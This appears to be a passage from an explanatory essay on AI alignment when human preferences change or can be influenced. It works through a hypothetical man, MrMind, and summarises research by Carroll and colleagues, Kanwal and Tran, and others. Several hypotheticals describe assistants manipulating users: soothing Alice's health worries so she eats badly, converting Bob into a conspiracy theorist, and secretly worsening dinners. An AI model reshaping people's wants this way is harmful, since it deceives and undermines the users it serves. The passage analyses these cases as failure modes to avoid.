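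An AI could instead do whatever people choose at the time. This avoids the problem of forgotten items, because MrMind can ask for a bath when he wants one. But the approach fails if the AI can change what he chooses. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might discover that soothing her worries about health works better than nagging her. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the request.

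Carroll and colleagues analyze such cases with a mathematical model in which an action can change two things, the state of the world and the standard by which the person judges it. They write the person's standard at time t as θₜ. At each step the AI takes an action, and the person's standard at that moment gives the result a score. An AI that follows the person's judgments as they occur tries to maximize the sum of these scores:

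total = R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

Here each R is the score a step receives under the standard in parentheses. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further one at +100. The total is back to zero after two steps and positive after three, so an AI that looks at least three steps ahead will convert him. An AI could have the same incentive to change MrMind if he would be easier to please without his tastes.

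Deferring to an idealized self, as in coherent extrapolated volition, removes Bob's corrupted scores from the sum. But an AI that does this can take away something a person wants now, based on a prediction he can't check, and somebody first has to choose the right idealized self. Even the right one can lead to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An AI that judges everything by that ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he is.

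They compare eight ways of choosing whose judgment counts and find a serious flaw in each. The table applies six of them to MrMind.

| Whose judgment counts | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| MrMind's at each moment | The AI changes him into someone easier to please |
| MrMind's at the end | Any change is acceptable if he approves of it afterward |
| MrMind's at the start | The AI holds him to tastes he has outgrown |
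| MrMind's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that, and without it he might have died within decades |
| An idealized MrMind's | The builders have to choose the ideal |
| Every MrMind he might become | The AI may be unable to do anything at all |

The last rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues, who proposed the rule, concede that it may be too strict to be useful, since in Bob's case it permits only inaction. It works rather well for MrMind's purposes because it is good at protecting things that people already have, though it is a poor guide to which improvements an AI should make. Keeping a kitchen stocked would pass, unless one of his possible selves wanted food kept out of reach. Removing his hunger would fail, because the present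 MrMind objects.

### What newer work adds

All three designs aim to protect preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that researchers should stop treating preferences as basic. It proposes instead to hold an AI to standards that suit its role and are negotiated by the people it affects. Doctors and waiters already work under such standards. A waiter brings what the customer ordered and doesn't try to find out what the customer would order after long reflection. An AI with a waiter's standards might suit MrMind better than one that studied his deepest values, provided that people like him took part in the negotiation.

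Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that people have a finished set of preferences for an AI to discover. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, they argue that preferences have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to general values, and that people partly form them by acting and answering questions. People express different preferences when they choose between options than when they rate or price them. An AI that studied MrMind might therefore get different answers if it asked him to rate scratching than if it asked what he would trade for it. It might also classify scratching as a momentary want, although MrMind said his concern was partly about identity.

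Kanwal and Tran conclude that an AI should satisfy people's preferences, and that its builders should also ensure it changes those preferences only in ways people would endorse on reflection, without manipulation. This would rule out an AI that made MrMind's dinners slightly worse each year. But their proposal is theoretical, and relying on reflective endorsement brings back the question of which self does the reflecting. They also note that schools and health services deliberately shape what people want, and that many people accept this for habits such as smoking. A designer who put potato chips in the same category as cigarettes could use this to justify changing people's desire for them.

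AI companies have begun to publish rules about influence for their current systems. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells them to help people on their own terms and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. It also treats influence that Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. That test would apply to the worsening dinners, which work only if MrMind doesn't know about them, but not to an AI that openly praised the pleasures of higher mathematics every day for a century. These rules are also written for assistants, and companies still have to train models to follow them.

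In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by the research group Forethought in 2025, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even a future of abundance, in which people are free to live as they like, could fall far short of the best one. A single moral mistake, such as a wrong view of what makes a life go well, could lose most of the possible value. They also doubt that people would all come to agree on the right view if they reflected for long enough, and place some of their hope in bargains between people who want different things. Their doubt counts against a plan that waits for everyone's improved wishes to agree. But MrMind would be easy to bargain with, because people with ambitions for distant galaxies could leave him a kitchen, a bed and some wood to carve while giving up very little.
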